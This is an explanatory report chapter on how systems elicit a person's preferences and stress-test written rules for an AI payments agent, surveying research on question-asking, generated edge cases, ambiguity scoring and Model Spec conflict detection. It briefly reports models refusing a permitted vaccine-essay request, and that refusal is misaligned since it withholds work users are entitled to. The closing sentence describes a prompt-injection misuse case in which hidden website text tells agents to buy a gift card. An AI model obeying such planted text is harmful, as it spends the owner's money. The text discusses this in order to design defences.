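C measures the person's effort, for instance in words typed. A measures disagreement, as the average gap between the person's decisions and the predicted ones. The weights α and β set how much each one counts. If a minute of the owner's time counts as much as one percentage point of disagreement, then two minutes of questions that leave 12 percent of payments misjudged (a total of 14) are better than five minutes that leave 10 percent misjudged (a total of 15).

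GATE doesn't calculate any of this while it runs. In the experiments, Li and colleagues gave everyone five minutes and compared only the disagreement, so their results show which kinds of question reveal the most in that time, but not how long the questioning should last.

### Three kinds of question

The June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote three kinds of question. Each participant saw only one kind and could answer at any length. Excerpts from three sessions about what counts as a valid email address show how the kinds differ.

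A *generated edge case* is a concrete example for a person to judge. One participant rejected an email address that had a dot and a plus sign in the name and ended in .co.uk. They then accepted an address with an underscore, a hyphen and digits in the name, one with a subdomain, and one with a dot in the name and a domain that began with digits. These verdicts are quick to give, but they don't explain the rejection. The dot can't be the reason, since the participant accepted a later address that had one, but it could be either the plus sign or the .co.uk ending.

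A *yes-or-no question* is about a general rule. GPT-4 asked another participant whether to allow subdomains and special characters such as the plus sign or underscore. The participant wanted to allow subdomains and underscores but not plus signs. This one answer settled the kind of point that four edge cases had left open, but only because the participant wrote more than yes or no.

An *open question* lets the person answer in their own words. GPT-4 asked a third participant which special characters to allow and where. The participant mentioned only a dot between names, which left plus signs unsettled. GPT-4 then asked about numbers and capital letters, and the participant wanted no capitals, because email should be "insensitive to that". This answer created a new boundary case, since it could mean rejecting any address that contains a capital, or accepting the address and treating the capital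 as lowercase.

Li and colleagues also tried letting people converse freely with the model. Its replies became repetitive and strayed from the task, so the researchers kept to fixed types of question.

### The experiment

Participants worked in one of three domains: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings look like valid email addresses. Some answered GPT-4's questions for five minutes, while others spent up to five minutes writing a paragraph of instructions. For articles only, two more groups labelled real examples, which the system picked at random for one group and for variety for the other. Each group had between 19 and 31 people.

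Everyone then judged 16 held-out articles, 28 bread scenarios or 54 email addresses. GPT-4 read each person's answers or instructions and estimated the probability that the person would say yes to each case. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. The final score was the improvement after five minutes. A second score, the area under the curve of improvement over time, gives more credit to methods that learn early.

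All three kinds of question improved GPT-4's predictions in every domain, compared with its predictions before it had any information about the participant. The improvement was statistically significant for every kind of question in the article and bread domains, but only for edge cases in the email domain.

In the 2023 preprint, GATE did better than instructions that people wrote themselves in 6 of 10 settings on the final score and 7 of 10 on the time-weighted score. (The count of ten is puzzling, because three kinds of question in three domains make only nine combinations.) Yes-or-no questions did better than written instructions in all three domains. The groups were small, though, and GATE's advantage over other methods was statistically significant only for articles and email.

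The email result is also less impressive than it sounds, because the questions were compared with written instructions that slightly worsened GPT-4's predictions. Some of that decline may be noise, but some participants' rules contradicted their own verdicts. One person allowed only .com and .co.uk addresses, then accepted one ending in .edu.

People also overrated their instructions. On a scale of 1 to 7, those who wrote about articles rated how well their paragraph covered their preferences at 5.3 on average. After seeing the test articles, they rated it 3.9. For bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

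When Li and colleagues published the study at a conference in 2025, they emphasized open questions more than they had before. Open questions significantly outperformed the alternatives for articles and email, and matched written instructions for bread. The researchers also reran some of the tests with Mixtral, a model whose weights anyone can download, and it did about as well as GPT-4.

Participants could look back at their earlier answers while judging the test cases, which may have inflated the scores. The researchers told them to follow their intuition if it conflicted with those answers, but had no way to check that they did.

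### Did the questions change people's minds?

A system that asks leading questions could raise its score by changing the person's views instead of learning them. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing people who had answered GPT-4's questions with people who had written instructions instead. For each held-out case, they plotted the share of each group that said yes. The two shares were generally close.

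This makes a large shift in one direction unlikely, but it doesn't rule out changes that cancel out. Questions about starving children might make some participants more lenient about theft, while questions about struggling shopkeepers make others stricter. The check also can't show that anyone's views were settled beforehand, because the people writing instructions had also spent up to five minutes thinking about the subject. To detect individual changes, the researchers would have needed each person's verdicts from before and after the questions.

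### Training a model to ask

GATE relies on the model's existing skill at asking questions. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) tried to train that skill using three models. The Roleplayer receives a short biography, such as that of a Brooklyn bistro owner. The Questioner doesn't see the biography. It receives an everyday request, such as one for a good book, and has up to three turns to ask the Roleplayer questions. The Oracle, GPT-4, sees the biography and the request and writes an ideal personal reply.

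For each pairing of a request with a biography, the Questioner holds ten conversations with the Roleplayer. The researchers keep the conversation that makes the ideal reply most probable, as measured by the original Questioner. They then train the Questioner on those conversations and repeat the process. They used 25,500 pairings, 500 of them for testing. After two rounds, GPT-4 rated the trained model's replies higher than the original model's on 72 percent of test tasks.

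Much of that gain seems to come from using the answers better rather than from asking better questions. In a further test, the original model wrote replies based on the trained model's conversations. These beat the replies it wrote from its own conversations at most 57 percent of the time, and the figure fell back to 50 percent after a third round. Andukuri and colleagues attribute this to the original model never having learned to use such conversations.

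They also found that a model trained only on the questions lost the ability to reply and just kept asking, so they had to include the model's own replies in the training. No human answered the questions or judged the results.

### Adding the calculation back

Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, gave the language model a narrower job. In their system, OPEN, GPT-4 lists ten features of news articles that readers might care about, such as whether an article discusses science. A statistical model assigns each feature an uncertain weight. It then picks the comparison with the highest expected information gain from about a thousand possible pairs of imaginary articles with two features each. GPT-4 turns that comparison into an ordinary question with two sample articles.

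After each answer, the system updates the weights. It predicts later choices with a standard formula:

P(a over b) = σ(θ · φ(a) − θ · φ(b))

Here φ(a) lists the features of article a, θ holds the person's weights, and σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50 percent and a difference of 1 gives 73 percent.

About 40 people in each condition answered questions for five minutes and then chose between articles in 15 pairs taken from The New York Times. The study measured how far and how quickly the system's accuracy rose. OPEN's comparisons worked better than GPT-4's own when both were used with the same predictor, and OPEN's formula predicted choices better than GPT-4 did from the same answers. But participants became significantly worse at conveying their preferences when they saw the comparisons as bare lists of features, without GPT-4's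 wording.

Handa and colleagues also had people rank the ten features by importance, but the rankings did not predict the same people's choices well. An owner may likewise know that price and convenience both matter without knowing how much of one they would give up for the other.

Some participants disliked the questions that GPT-4 wrote on its own. One felt that the chatbot had its own "agenda", another complained that it kept asking the same thing, and a third wasn't sure what the purpose was. The user study in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) examines a remedy for the last complaint. Before people compare a robot's movements, they get an explanation of which feature the robot is uncertain about, such as its distance from a laptop. But the researchers had told participants in advance what the robot should do, so the study concerns how well people convey an assigned preference rather than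 how to find out an unstated one.

OPEN also needs a fixed list of features, which would be hard to write for everything an agent might buy. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) has the model write the hypotheses as well. In a guessing game about animals, the model proposes 20 animals that fit the answers so far and five possible questions. It then answers each question for each animal, and the system asks the question that splits the animals most evenly. This is the halving strategy with hypotheses the model generates during the game. This method found the right animal in fewer questions than when the model chose the questions itself.

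This method, like the shopping experiment by Piriyakulkij and colleagues, assumes that each hypothesis implies a definite answer. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. It has the language model estimate the probability of each answer under each hypothesis, then uses those probabilities to calculate the full expected information gain. Because the probabilities are already available, calculating this better score requires no further output from the model.

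Their system also checks every hypothesis against every earlier answer and discards any that don't fit. This mattered a great deal, because language models often propose hypotheses that earlier answers have ruled out. The table shows how often GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, identified one of 100 animals within 20 questions.

| How the system chose questions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o simply asked | 45% |
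| GPT-4o reasoned in writing before asking | 62% |
| GPT-4o judged which candidate question was most informative | 70% |
| Most even split | 83% |
| Full expected information gain | 93% |
| Full expected information gain, but without discarding contradicted hypotheses | 25% |

Across six models and three subjects, the full method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with simply asking. However, discarding hypotheses carries the same risk from mistaken answers as plain halving.

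The method helped less with preferences than with animals. For each of 200 written profiles of film tastes, the system asked five multiple-choice questions and recommended ten films, which the model playing the user then rated. The full method produced better recommendations than simply asking, but choosing whichever question had the least predictable answer did not.

It is unclear how much of this advantage remains with current models. Kobalczyk and colleagues found that selecting questions by calculation helped less when the model was more capable, but in Choudhury and colleagues' animal game, GPT-4o gained slightly more than the smaller GPT-4o mini. Both teams used models well behind the best now available, which may be much better at choosing questions unaided.

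Some later methods change what the system is trying to learn. Wang et al. (2025), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, fine-tune a language model to predict a respondent's later answers, and choose questions by simulating the possible replies. They tested this on opinion polls and student assessment. *VISTA* (2026) scores each survey question by how much it would reveal about the answers to a set of target questions, rather than about the person in general. It stops asking questions when the best remaining one scores below a set fraction of the best score at the start. For the owner, the target questions would be about the payments the agent is likely to face.

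### Simulated people

Apart from OPEN's, most of these results come from language models simulating users. This makes experiments cheap enough to run thousands of times, but a method that works on simulated users may not work on real people.

Li and colleagues tested this directly by rerunning GATE with GPT-4 answering as a set of simulated people. For articles, each person had a brief biography; for email, an exact pattern that valid addresses must match; and for bread, a moral theory such as Kant's ethics or utilitarianism. The methods that did well with simulated people had generally also done well with real people for articles and email, but not for bread.

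This is probably because few people judge theft by a single theory. One participant accepted stealing bread to feed a family but objected to taking it to get back at the company that made it, and another objected to breaking into a closed shop because of the damage. An owner's views about payments may be similar. A short description can capture a limit on booking fees, as it can an email format, but whether to let a subscription lapse may depend on reasons that nobody would think to put in a biography.

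Simulated users also tend to be too cooperative. Kobalczyk and colleagues note that real people answer incorrectly or say they don't know, but their model omits such answers for simplicity. A simulated owner could give a confident opinion on lounge passes even if the real owner has none, which would hide one of the main difficulties of the task.

Varying the simulated user helps show how fragile a result is. STaR-GATE's 72 percent fell to 65 percent when a different model played the Roleplayer, and it never exceeded 62 percent with a third. BED-LLM kept its advantage when one model asked the questions and a different one answered. That is reassuring about differences between models, but a tired or inconsistent person may differ from all of them. Larger tests with real people are possible, as *PRISM-X* (2026) shows. Its researchers brought back 530 people who had rated AI replies in an earlier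 study, and each person compared four models, including one tuned to their own earlier ratings.

### Edge cases or open questions?

Open questions work well when a person has a few broad preferences and can name them. Someone who enjoys science and tennis can say so in one sentence, but a system that shows one article at a time may need many verdicts to learn the same thing. This fits GATE's results for articles, where open questions did especially well. However, people answer open questions only with what comes to mind. The participant who mentioned a dot between names probably had a view on plus signs but didn't think of them.

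An edge case reminds the person of a detail they forgot. Participants felt that GATE raised more points they hadn't considered in the email and bread tasks, where edge cases are less intuitive, than in the article task. But each answer covers only one situation, and a "no" without an explanation leaves the reason unclear. GATE partly avoided this problem by letting people explain their answers, so the results would probably be worse for an interface with only buttons.

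The email results are weak evidence that edge cases suit technical rules best. Edge cases were the only kind of question that did significantly better than no questioning, but each group had only about 20 people, so the other kinds may have missed significance by chance. Establishing a difference would require testing the kinds of question directly against each other.

The system can also present a case without an answer and ask the user to supply one. Kobalczyk and colleagues compared two ways of asking about a computer program. In one, the system proposes an input and its expected output, and the user confirms or rejects the pair. In the other, the system proposes only the input, and the user supplies the output. After four questions, asking for the output led to more accurate programs. But a stored correct program gave all the answers, so the experiment couldn't measure human effort, and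 the researchers suggest that supplying outputs would be harder for a person.

The system could likewise ask the owner "The agent pays a $12 baggage charge. Is that right?" or "A $12 baggage charge appears at checkout. What should the agent do?" A yes or no provides at most one bit of information. A choice among pay, ask first and never pay can provide up to 1.58 bits, and a free answer could add a condition, such as "pay if I've already said I'm bringing a suitcase". The most informative question would list every possible policy and ask which is right, but the owner would have to read the whole list.

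The best kind of question also depends on how the answers are used. In OPEN's experiments, open questions far outperformed comparisons when GPT-4 made the predictions. But the best overall result came from comparisons, because OPEN's formula could use them precisely and couldn't process free text.

One way to combine the two is to use each for a different step. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), participants describe the kinds of screen design they like and also judge eight pairs of designs. A language model uses the description to generate new designs, and a second model uses the eight judgments to choose among them. A payments agent could first ask its owner what would annoy them about how it spends money, then draft a policy from the answer and test it with edge cases. GATE and OPEN gave each participant only one kind of question, so neither experiment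 tested that order.

It is less clear how much effort the questions take than how much information they provide. GATE's participants generally found answering questions less demanding than writing instructions, especially when judging examples or answering yes-or-no questions. Handa and colleagues found no clear difference in mental demand between open questions and comparisons. People may still resent a question when they expected a result. In a study in *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), participants compared possible replies to a chat message and most often preferred a direct answer over a follow-up question. They were more receptive to follow-up questions when the message asked for advice or described a dilemma. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) reports that reactions to being questioned seemed to vary more between people than between tasks, so a fixed number of questions would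 probably be too many for some owners and too few for others.

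## Generating cases that expose a weak written rule

The owner's first verdicts have produced a draft policy for the payments agent. Two of its rules are "Pay unavoidable fees of up to $5 on bookings I requested" and "Do not offer me extras." The system can now read the draft and look for cases that its wording handles badly.

The draft has several weaknesses. "Unavoidable" is vague, and "bookings" may be too narrow, since a dinner order isn't a booking. An agent could obey the ban on extras and still cost the owner money. The draft also doesn't cover refunds. As the owner adds rules, some may contradict each other. No single technique is good at finding all of these problems.

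### From a weak phrase to a test case

*Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets members of an online community write and test instructions for a shared chatbot on Discord, a chat platform where each community has its own server. Members write each of the bot's tasks as a trigger, which describes when the bot should reply, and an action, which describes how. One group wanted the bot to reply whenever somebody said something "questionable or suspicious", a phrase its members could easily interpret in different ways.

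Botender looks for such problems in four steps.

1. A detector reads the trigger and the action and picks out a phrase that may cause trouble.
2. A generator writes a message that should bring the trouble out, names the channel where it appears, and records what the case should show.
3. The bot answers the message under the current instructions.
4. An evaluator reads the whole case, including the bot's reply, and keeps it only if it really does show the problem.

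Three versions of this pipeline run in parallel. One searches for ambiguous wording, one for wording that is too narrow, and one for harm to the community, such as a bot that enforces the rules so strictly that newcomers stop posting. A selector then picks five of the surviving cases to show to members. The third step matters because many phrases look vague but cause no trouble in practice.

Applied to the owner's draft, the three pipelines might produce these cases:

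| Weakness | Phrase | Generated case | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | "unavoidable fees" | An airline's site asks for a $4 seat fee. The free option, a random seat, is at the bottom of the page. | Pays the $4 |
| Too narrow | "bookings I requested" | The owner orders dinner, and the restaurant adds a required $1 bag charge. | Stops to ask, because an order is not a booking |
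| Harmful when followed | "Do not offer me extras" | Adding a suitcase costs $20 now and $60 at the airport. | Books the flight without mentioning suitcases |

When a member gives the bot's reply a thumbs up or down, Botender saves the case. After someone edits the instructions, Botender reruns all the saved cases and shows the new replies. Software engineers call this *regression testing*, which means repeating old tests to check that a fix hasn't broken something that used to work. People who write prompts often break a scenario they fixed earlier while fixing a new one.

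Suppose the owner raises the fee limit to $15 so that the agent can pay a $12 baggage charge. A saved case might then show that the agent would also pay an $11 "service fee" that the owner had refused. Botender's replies are free text, so a person has to read each new one. A payments agent chooses among pay, ask first and never pay, so a program could compare its new decisions with the saved verdicts. Passing these tests doesn't show that the policy will handle new cases well, since the owner wrote it to fit the saved ones.

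### Did the cases help?

Kuo and colleagues first tested the case generator with 90 people with experience of online communities. Each person read one of nine sets of bot instructions and two sets of five cases, without knowing which set came from Botender. The other set contained standard test cases, which an algorithm had made relevant to the instructions but not deliberately difficult.

Most participants said Botender's set revealed more problems. They also agreed more strongly that its cases showed how to improve the instructions (average rating 4.1 versus 3.5) and that people might disagree about the bot's reply (3.9 versus 3.2). The differences for single cases were small but statistically significant.

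This is good evidence that a model finds more problems when a system tells it to look for them. But the participants judged instructions somebody else had written, and nobody measured whether the instructions improved after people revised them.

In the second study, 31 people on six Discord servers used Botender for five days to build bots for their own communities, which ranged from five friends to a student organization with 429 members. They made 137 proposals, put 69 tasks into use and saved 800 cases, 95 percent of which Botender had generated. When researchers asked why they had made an edit, participants cited specific cases for 59 percent of edits and general issues for 37 percent.

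The study required some of that activity. Each participant received $100 and had to create or edit at least one proposal a day. Botender also made people vote on at least one case before they could save an edit, and voting on a generated case saved that case. The study had no comparison group.

Individual decisions are more persuasive than these totals. One group hesitated to approve a "gaslighting" bot after its replies dismissed people's feelings. Another group argued about a task that mentioned religion, then agreed to use it after the test cases showed that the bot handled the subject appropriately. Both groups learned something from the replies that they had not learned from the instructions alone.

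Participants also wanted cases that would trigger two tasks at once, which Botender doesn't generate. Some had expected their votes to change the bot and were surprised that they had to rewrite the instructions themselves.

### Cases that separate two similar rules

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) describes DELTA, a method that starts from two versions of the same rule rather than from a phrase that looks weak, as Botender does. DELTA gives both versions to a language model and asks for three short, realistic scenarios that comply with the first version but violate the second. Since the two versions usually have similar aims, the model has to build each scenario around the details that differ.

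For example, one version of the owner's rule about fees could set a limit of $5, and another could set a limit of 5 percent of the price. A $4 fee on a $20 train ticket complies with the first and violates the second. The halving strategy uses the same kind of question, one on which two hypotheses disagree. DELTA's model writes such a case directly, so the system doesn't have to search for one among many candidates.

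DELTA then measures how much people disagree about what a rule means. Each rater reads a rule and a case and answers two questions: does the rule permit this, and does the rule prohibit it? A rater who says that it permits the case and doesn't prohibit it counts as 1, and one who says the opposite counts as 0. A rater who says that it does neither counts as 0.5. If x is the average across raters, the disagreement score is

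d = 4x(1 − x)

Suppose that 7 of 10 raters say the rule permits the case and the other 3 say it prohibits it. Then x is 0.7, and d is 4 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.84. The formula comes from the chance that two verdicts drawn at random from the pool will conflict, which here is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. That chance can never exceed 0.5, so doubling it gives a score between 0 and 1. A split of nine to one scores 0.36 and a unanimous verdict scores 0. The rule's overall DELTA score is the average across all the cases. (Related work measures the same sort of disagreement as entropy.)

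The score is also 0.84 if four raters say "permitted" and six say that the rule neither permits nor prohibits the case, because x is again 0.7. Dong and colleagues show how to split the score into two parts. In this example, 0.60 comes from raters who can't tell what the rule implies and 0.24 from differences between raters. In the seven-to-three example, all 0.84 comes from differences between raters. Separating the two parts helps in repairing the rule, because undecided raters suggest that it doesn't address the case, while raters divided between "permitted" and "prohibited" suggest that its wording can be read in two ways.

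A low score means only that people agree on what the rule implies. "Never pay any fee" would score close to zero on the owner's cases, but the owner would reject it.

### Simulated raters and human ones

Hiring 30 people to judge dozens of cases under dozens of rules is expensive, so DELTA can use simulated raters. One model invents stakeholders with opposing interests and describes each briefly. A second model then answers the two questions as each stakeholder would. Dong and colleagues used a light model with reasoning switched off as this second model, because reasoning tends to make the simulated answers more alike.

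One study compared simulated and human raters on 20 university speech policies. The policies ranged from a ban on physical violence to a statement that the university "affirms its commitment to truth". Thirty people rated each policy, with equal numbers of Democrats, Republicans and independents.

The rankings from simulated and human raters had a correlation of 0.48 (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship), which is a moderate match in a single domain. Asking a model to rate each policy's ambiguity directly matched the human rankings much less closely, even when the prompt told it to imagine how people might disagree about particular situations.

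The correlation may have been lower because human raters were instructed to apply the policy like a referee and set aside their own views, while simulated raters were prompted to answer from their own point of view. The comparison also used 20 real campus controversies, so it provides no evidence about the quality of the cases DELTA generates.

Dong and colleagues also built a set of rules designed to mislead a reader. Half sounded vague but gave clear results when applied, and half sounded precise but contained a disputed term. DELTA separated the two kinds correctly, while models that rated the text directly put them in nearly the reverse order. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed this test to expose the weakness of direct ratings. It still shows why asking a model whether a rule is clear isn't enough, since a word like "unavoidable" can sound precise but be hard to apply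 to a $4 seat fee.

### Looking for conflicts in a long document

Rules also fail in combination, and longer documents have more combinations of rules. OpenAI's Model Spec is a published document describing how the company's models should behave. To find its weak points, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated requests in which two good aims conflict, as they report in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*.

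The researchers began with a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a model wrote a request that an assistant could not answer without trading one value against the other. In one example, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats. The researchers also generated versions in which the user already leaned towards one of the values, because an assistant can often give a neutral answer to a neutral request. This produced more than 410,000 requests, including a varied subset of about 300,000.

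Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, a language model wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favoring it, and the researchers used the scale to score the twelve models' answers. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the scores on whichever of the two values divided the models more. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement among most of the models.

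To connect disagreement among models with faults in the specification, the researchers looked at five OpenAI models. If the specification is clear, at least one of five very different answers should comply with it. If none does, there may be no way to comply. Three models judged the answers by majority vote, and one of them, OpenAI's o3, was also among the five being tested.

All five models failed together on 1.1 percent of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1 percent of requests where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. The rate was 0.7 percent where the OpenAI models disagreed least and 9.7 percent where they disagreed most. The paper's headline figure comes from these comparisons: violations by all the models are 5 to 13 times as common where models disagree.

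Reading the flagged requests revealed real conflicts. For instance, the Model Spec required models to assume that users have good intentions and also to withhold dangerous information. When a request could be legitimate research, the model broke one of these rules whether it answered or refused.

The failure rates are uncertain, because any two judges agreed on only about 68 to 77 percent of answers. If one judge's objection had been enough to count an answer as a failure, the 9.7 percent would have been 49.4 percent. By majority vote, at least one model gave an acceptable answer to nine in ten of even the most divisive requests. Disagreement among models is therefore a good way to choose which cases a person should read first, but it does not prove that a rule is defective.

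### Why disagreement between models is only a proxy

There is no strong reason to expect that the cases models disagree on are also the ones an owner is unsure about. In ReQueST, described earlier, the four networks had all learned from one user's labels, so their disagreement reflected uncertainty about that user. Commercial models that read the owner's draft have no other information about the owner. They could all agree to renew the subscription at four in the morning even though the owner has never thought about it, or disagree about lounge passes even though the owner has a firm view.

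*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) uses disagreement between models to repair the definitions that content moderators work from. Models from different companies label the same real conversations. Where the labels differ, an AI system traces the difference to a passage in the definition and drafts a correction, which a person accepts, changes or rejects. Models may also disagree because some of them apply rules badly.

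Replacing a one-paragraph definition with a detailed document cut disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57. One small model still disagreed with the others far more often. Berlin and Swanda of Cisco attribute this to the model's limited ability to follow the document's logic, so further corrections to the wording would not have helped.

Models can also agree with each other while all breaking a written rule. All the OpenAI models that Zhang and colleagues tested refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the Model Spec they were supposed to present any point on a spectrum of opinion. A search for cases where models disagree would have missed this one.

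Berlin and Swanda insist on using models from different companies, because related models share biases and may agree on a reading that the text doesn't support. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer tend to make the same mistakes, which supports that choice. But it also found that the mistakes of more accurate models overlap more, so using the best model from each company may provide less independence than it seems to.

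### Checking the text for contradictions

Another option is to look for contradictions in the document itself, without testing any model's behavior. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) does this with the August 2026 version of the Model Spec. Its system, VeriSpec, breaks the text into 405 rules and records when each one applies, what it requires, and any exceptions or examples that affect its meaning.

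VeriSpec sorts the rules into 32 groups by topic and level of authority to avoid comparing every pair, which would take more than 80,000 checks, mostly between unrelated rules. It compares rules only within a level because the Model Spec already defines which level takes precedence in a conflict.

A language model then reads each group five times. To report that two rules contradict each other, it must generate a concrete situation in which both apply, argue that no response could satisfy both, and explain why the exceptions and examples don't resolve the conflict.

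VeriSpec reported 13 contradictions, and two human reviewers confirmed five. When the researchers used the same groups but stopped requiring evidence, the model reported 221 contradictions, of which three were real. When they put the whole document into a single prompt, it reported 16, and none were real. In many of the false reports, the model had overlooked an exception elsewhere in the document.

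In one confirmed case, a developer wants a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" and will feed the output straight into another program. One rule forbids the model from adding comments to such output, but another requires it to point out false premises.

A different confirmed case is debatable. One rule says that the assistant *may* be polite to avoid making certain worries worse, and the other forbids flattery, so an assistant that withholds reassurance breaks neither rule. Nobody knows how many contradictions the document contains, so the study also can't show how many VeriSpec missed. OpenAI's developers responded positively to all five reports and began discussing them.

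The owner's policy is much shorter, but it could develop the same problem. Suppose the owner adds "Tell me about anything that would save me more than $20." A $15 railcard that takes $40 off a ticket is both an extra and a saving, so the agent can't obey the new rule without breaking the ban on extras.

### Finding regions that no rule covers

None of these methods is well suited to finding subjects that the rules never mention. *Policy Maps* (Lam, Bigham and colleagues, 2025) starts from existing cases instead. Its tool, Policy Projector, places a large set of inputs and model outputs on a two-dimensional map, with similar texts close together. The user can then add a layer of *concepts*, which are named groups of cases such as "medical advice", and a layer of if-then rules that refer to those concepts.

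In the paper's example, a designer notices a cluster of cases far from the others and finds that they concern disputed territories. The rule layer shows that no rule applies there, and the nearest concepts are "Weapons" and "Terrorism". The designer creates a new concept from the cluster and uses the tool to generate similar cases. Some results concern historical conflicts, so the designer narrows the definition to ongoing ones. Finally, the designer adds a rule requiring the model to stay neutral on such conflicts and leave out violent descriptions.

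An owner could map a year of transactions the same way. A cluster of refunds with no rule nearby would be easy to see, even if the owner had never thought about refunds. But the map, like any pool of past cases, would leave out anything that hasn't happened yet.

Lam and colleagues tried the tool with 12 AI safety specialists at Apple. The specialists first spent five minutes looking for gaps in a list of harm categories, and four found none. All 12 found gaps once they had the map and 400 sample messages with AI-written summaries. But everyone used the list first, so the extra time may explain part of the difference.

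The specialists defined 31 new concepts, 28 of which occurred to only one specialist each. This suggests that even people with the same expertise notice different gaps. One specialist wrote a rule that the summarizer should pass on threats with a warning instead of blocking them, because the recipient may be in danger.

The tool can also suggest missing concepts. To test this, the researchers hid 8 of the 18 categories in a labeled set of conversations. A single run recovered 40 percent of the hidden categories on average, and three runs together recovered 72.5 percent. The suggestions repeatedly missed adult content and conspiracy theories. Lam and colleagues suspect this was because their prompt asked for potential harms, which may have steered the model towards more obvious ones such as violence.

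### What generated cases miss

A generated case can fit the request and still be unlikely or hard to judge. One of DELTA's cases, for a debate about prison numbers, combines a presumption against short sentences with community orders, fines, curfews, treatment, a seven-day limit on custody for technical probation breaches, extra probation staff and quarterly reports. A person who rejects it could be objecting to any of these measures.

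An unlikely case, even one that is easy to read, may lead the owner to add a clause, and every clause makes the policy longer and harder for the agent to follow. ReQueST gave realism an explicit weight when it searched for cases. Botender's evaluator checks whether a case illustrates the problem, which is different from checking whether it is likely to happen. A simple safeguard would be to compare each generated case with the agent's transaction log and show the owner how often anything similar has occurred.

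Another problem is that a model that keeps answering the same prompt soon produces variations on cases it has already written. DELTA requests cases in small batches from many different pairs of rules. Dong and colleagues found that a rule's rank settles well before they have used all the cases in a set. But this only shows that the cases in the set resemble one another, and a new set could contain problems that the first one missed.

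Zhang and colleagues used three models to write their requests because each tended to write about different topics. To reduce near-duplicates, they used an algorithm that repeatedly selects the request furthest in meaning from those already chosen, favoring requests on which models disagree.

Shared blind spots are harder to deal with. Botender's detector, generator, bot, evaluator and selector all run on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. If that model interprets "unavoidable" to include any fee that a website presents as required, the detector is unlikely to flag the word. The bot then pays such fees, and the evaluator doesn't mark this as a problem. The owner never sees the case, so they can't tell this rule from one that has no problems.

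Some gaps come from what models refuse to write. Zhang and colleagues report that scenarios with serious biological or chemical risks are underrepresented in their data, because the generators' safety measures blocked many of them. Xie and colleagues had to replace the names of OpenAI and its models in the Model Spec before some models would analyze it in depth. Cases generated for a payments agent may similarly underrepresent fraud, where the owner particularly needs clear rules.

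The format of the cases also limits what they can reveal. Botender's cases consist of one message and one reply, but an agent acts many times. It could pay twenty $4 fees in an afternoon without once exceeding the owner's $5 limit, and no case about a single fee would show this.

Using a different company's model to write the cases and adding real incidents should both help. People can also contribute cases, as they did in PolicyCraft, an earlier system for drafting community rules. In Botender's five-day trial, participants could enter cases by hand at any time, but they entered only about 40 of the 800 saved cases.

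## Scenario methods from requirements engineering

Software engineers faced the owner's problem decades ago, when clients approved a written description of a system and then disliked the result. Goguen and Linde (1993), in *Techniques for Requirements Elicitation*, cite research showing that many large projects fail because of inadequate requirements. They argue that engineers can't simply collect requirements from a client, because the client has no ready-made picture of the system. The client knows what the business needs and the engineers know what is technically possible, so they have to combine this knowledge in conversation.

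Goguen and Linde use one case to show that people can agree to a plan without understanding what it will be like to use. A group of workers wanted a space where they could work together, and agreed to an addition that stuck out from a long table. Once it was built, its angle made it harder for them to look at documents together. An owner who approves a draft policy after reading it may be making the same mistake.

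### What people leave unsaid

People can do many things that they can't describe. For example, most adults can tie their shoelaces but explain it badly. Philosophers call this *tacit knowledge*, and social scientists call the mismatch between what people describe and what they do the *say-do problem*. Goguen and Linde advise against asking people to describe activities they don't normally describe, and against believing the answers. An owner who has never described their attitude to fees may state a rule they don't follow. Judging a specific $3 fee is easier because it only requires a decision.

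People also leave out facts that seem self-evident. Berry, Kamsties and Krieger (2003), in *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification*, take this point from Gause and Weinberg. The reader can make things worse through *unconscious disambiguation*, taking the first meaning that comes to mind without noticing that there are others.

Their handbook includes a requirement to turn off a tank's pumps once the water level has stayed above 100 meters for more than four seconds. The level could be the mean over those four seconds, the median, the root mean square (an average that gives high values more weight) or the minimum. The engineers assumed it was the minimum and didn't notice the other interpretations. But the tank had large, fast waves. If the waves move the level between 99 and 109 meters every second or two, all three averages are about 104 while the minimum is 99, so the pumps keep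 running.

Berry and colleagues admit that they didn't see the ambiguity either, because nothing in the text mentioned waves. In still water, all four readings give the same result, so a test in a calm tank would not reveal the ambiguity.

An owner could create the same ambiguity by writing "Tell me if my taxi spending stays above $100 a week for a month." Suppose the owner spends $180, $170, $90 and $160 over four weeks. The average is $150, but one week is below $100. To find this boundary case, a system has to account for weekly spending going up and down.

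### From scenarios to obstacles

A *scenario* is a step-by-step account of how people and a system interact. *Requirements Elicitation* (Sutcliffe and Sawyer, 2013) lists scenarios, interviews and prototypes among the basic, well-understood techniques for finding out what users need. Engineers also write *misuse cases*, scenarios in which somebody abuses the system. In a misuse case for the payments agent, somebody could hide text on a website instructing visiting agents to buy a gift card.

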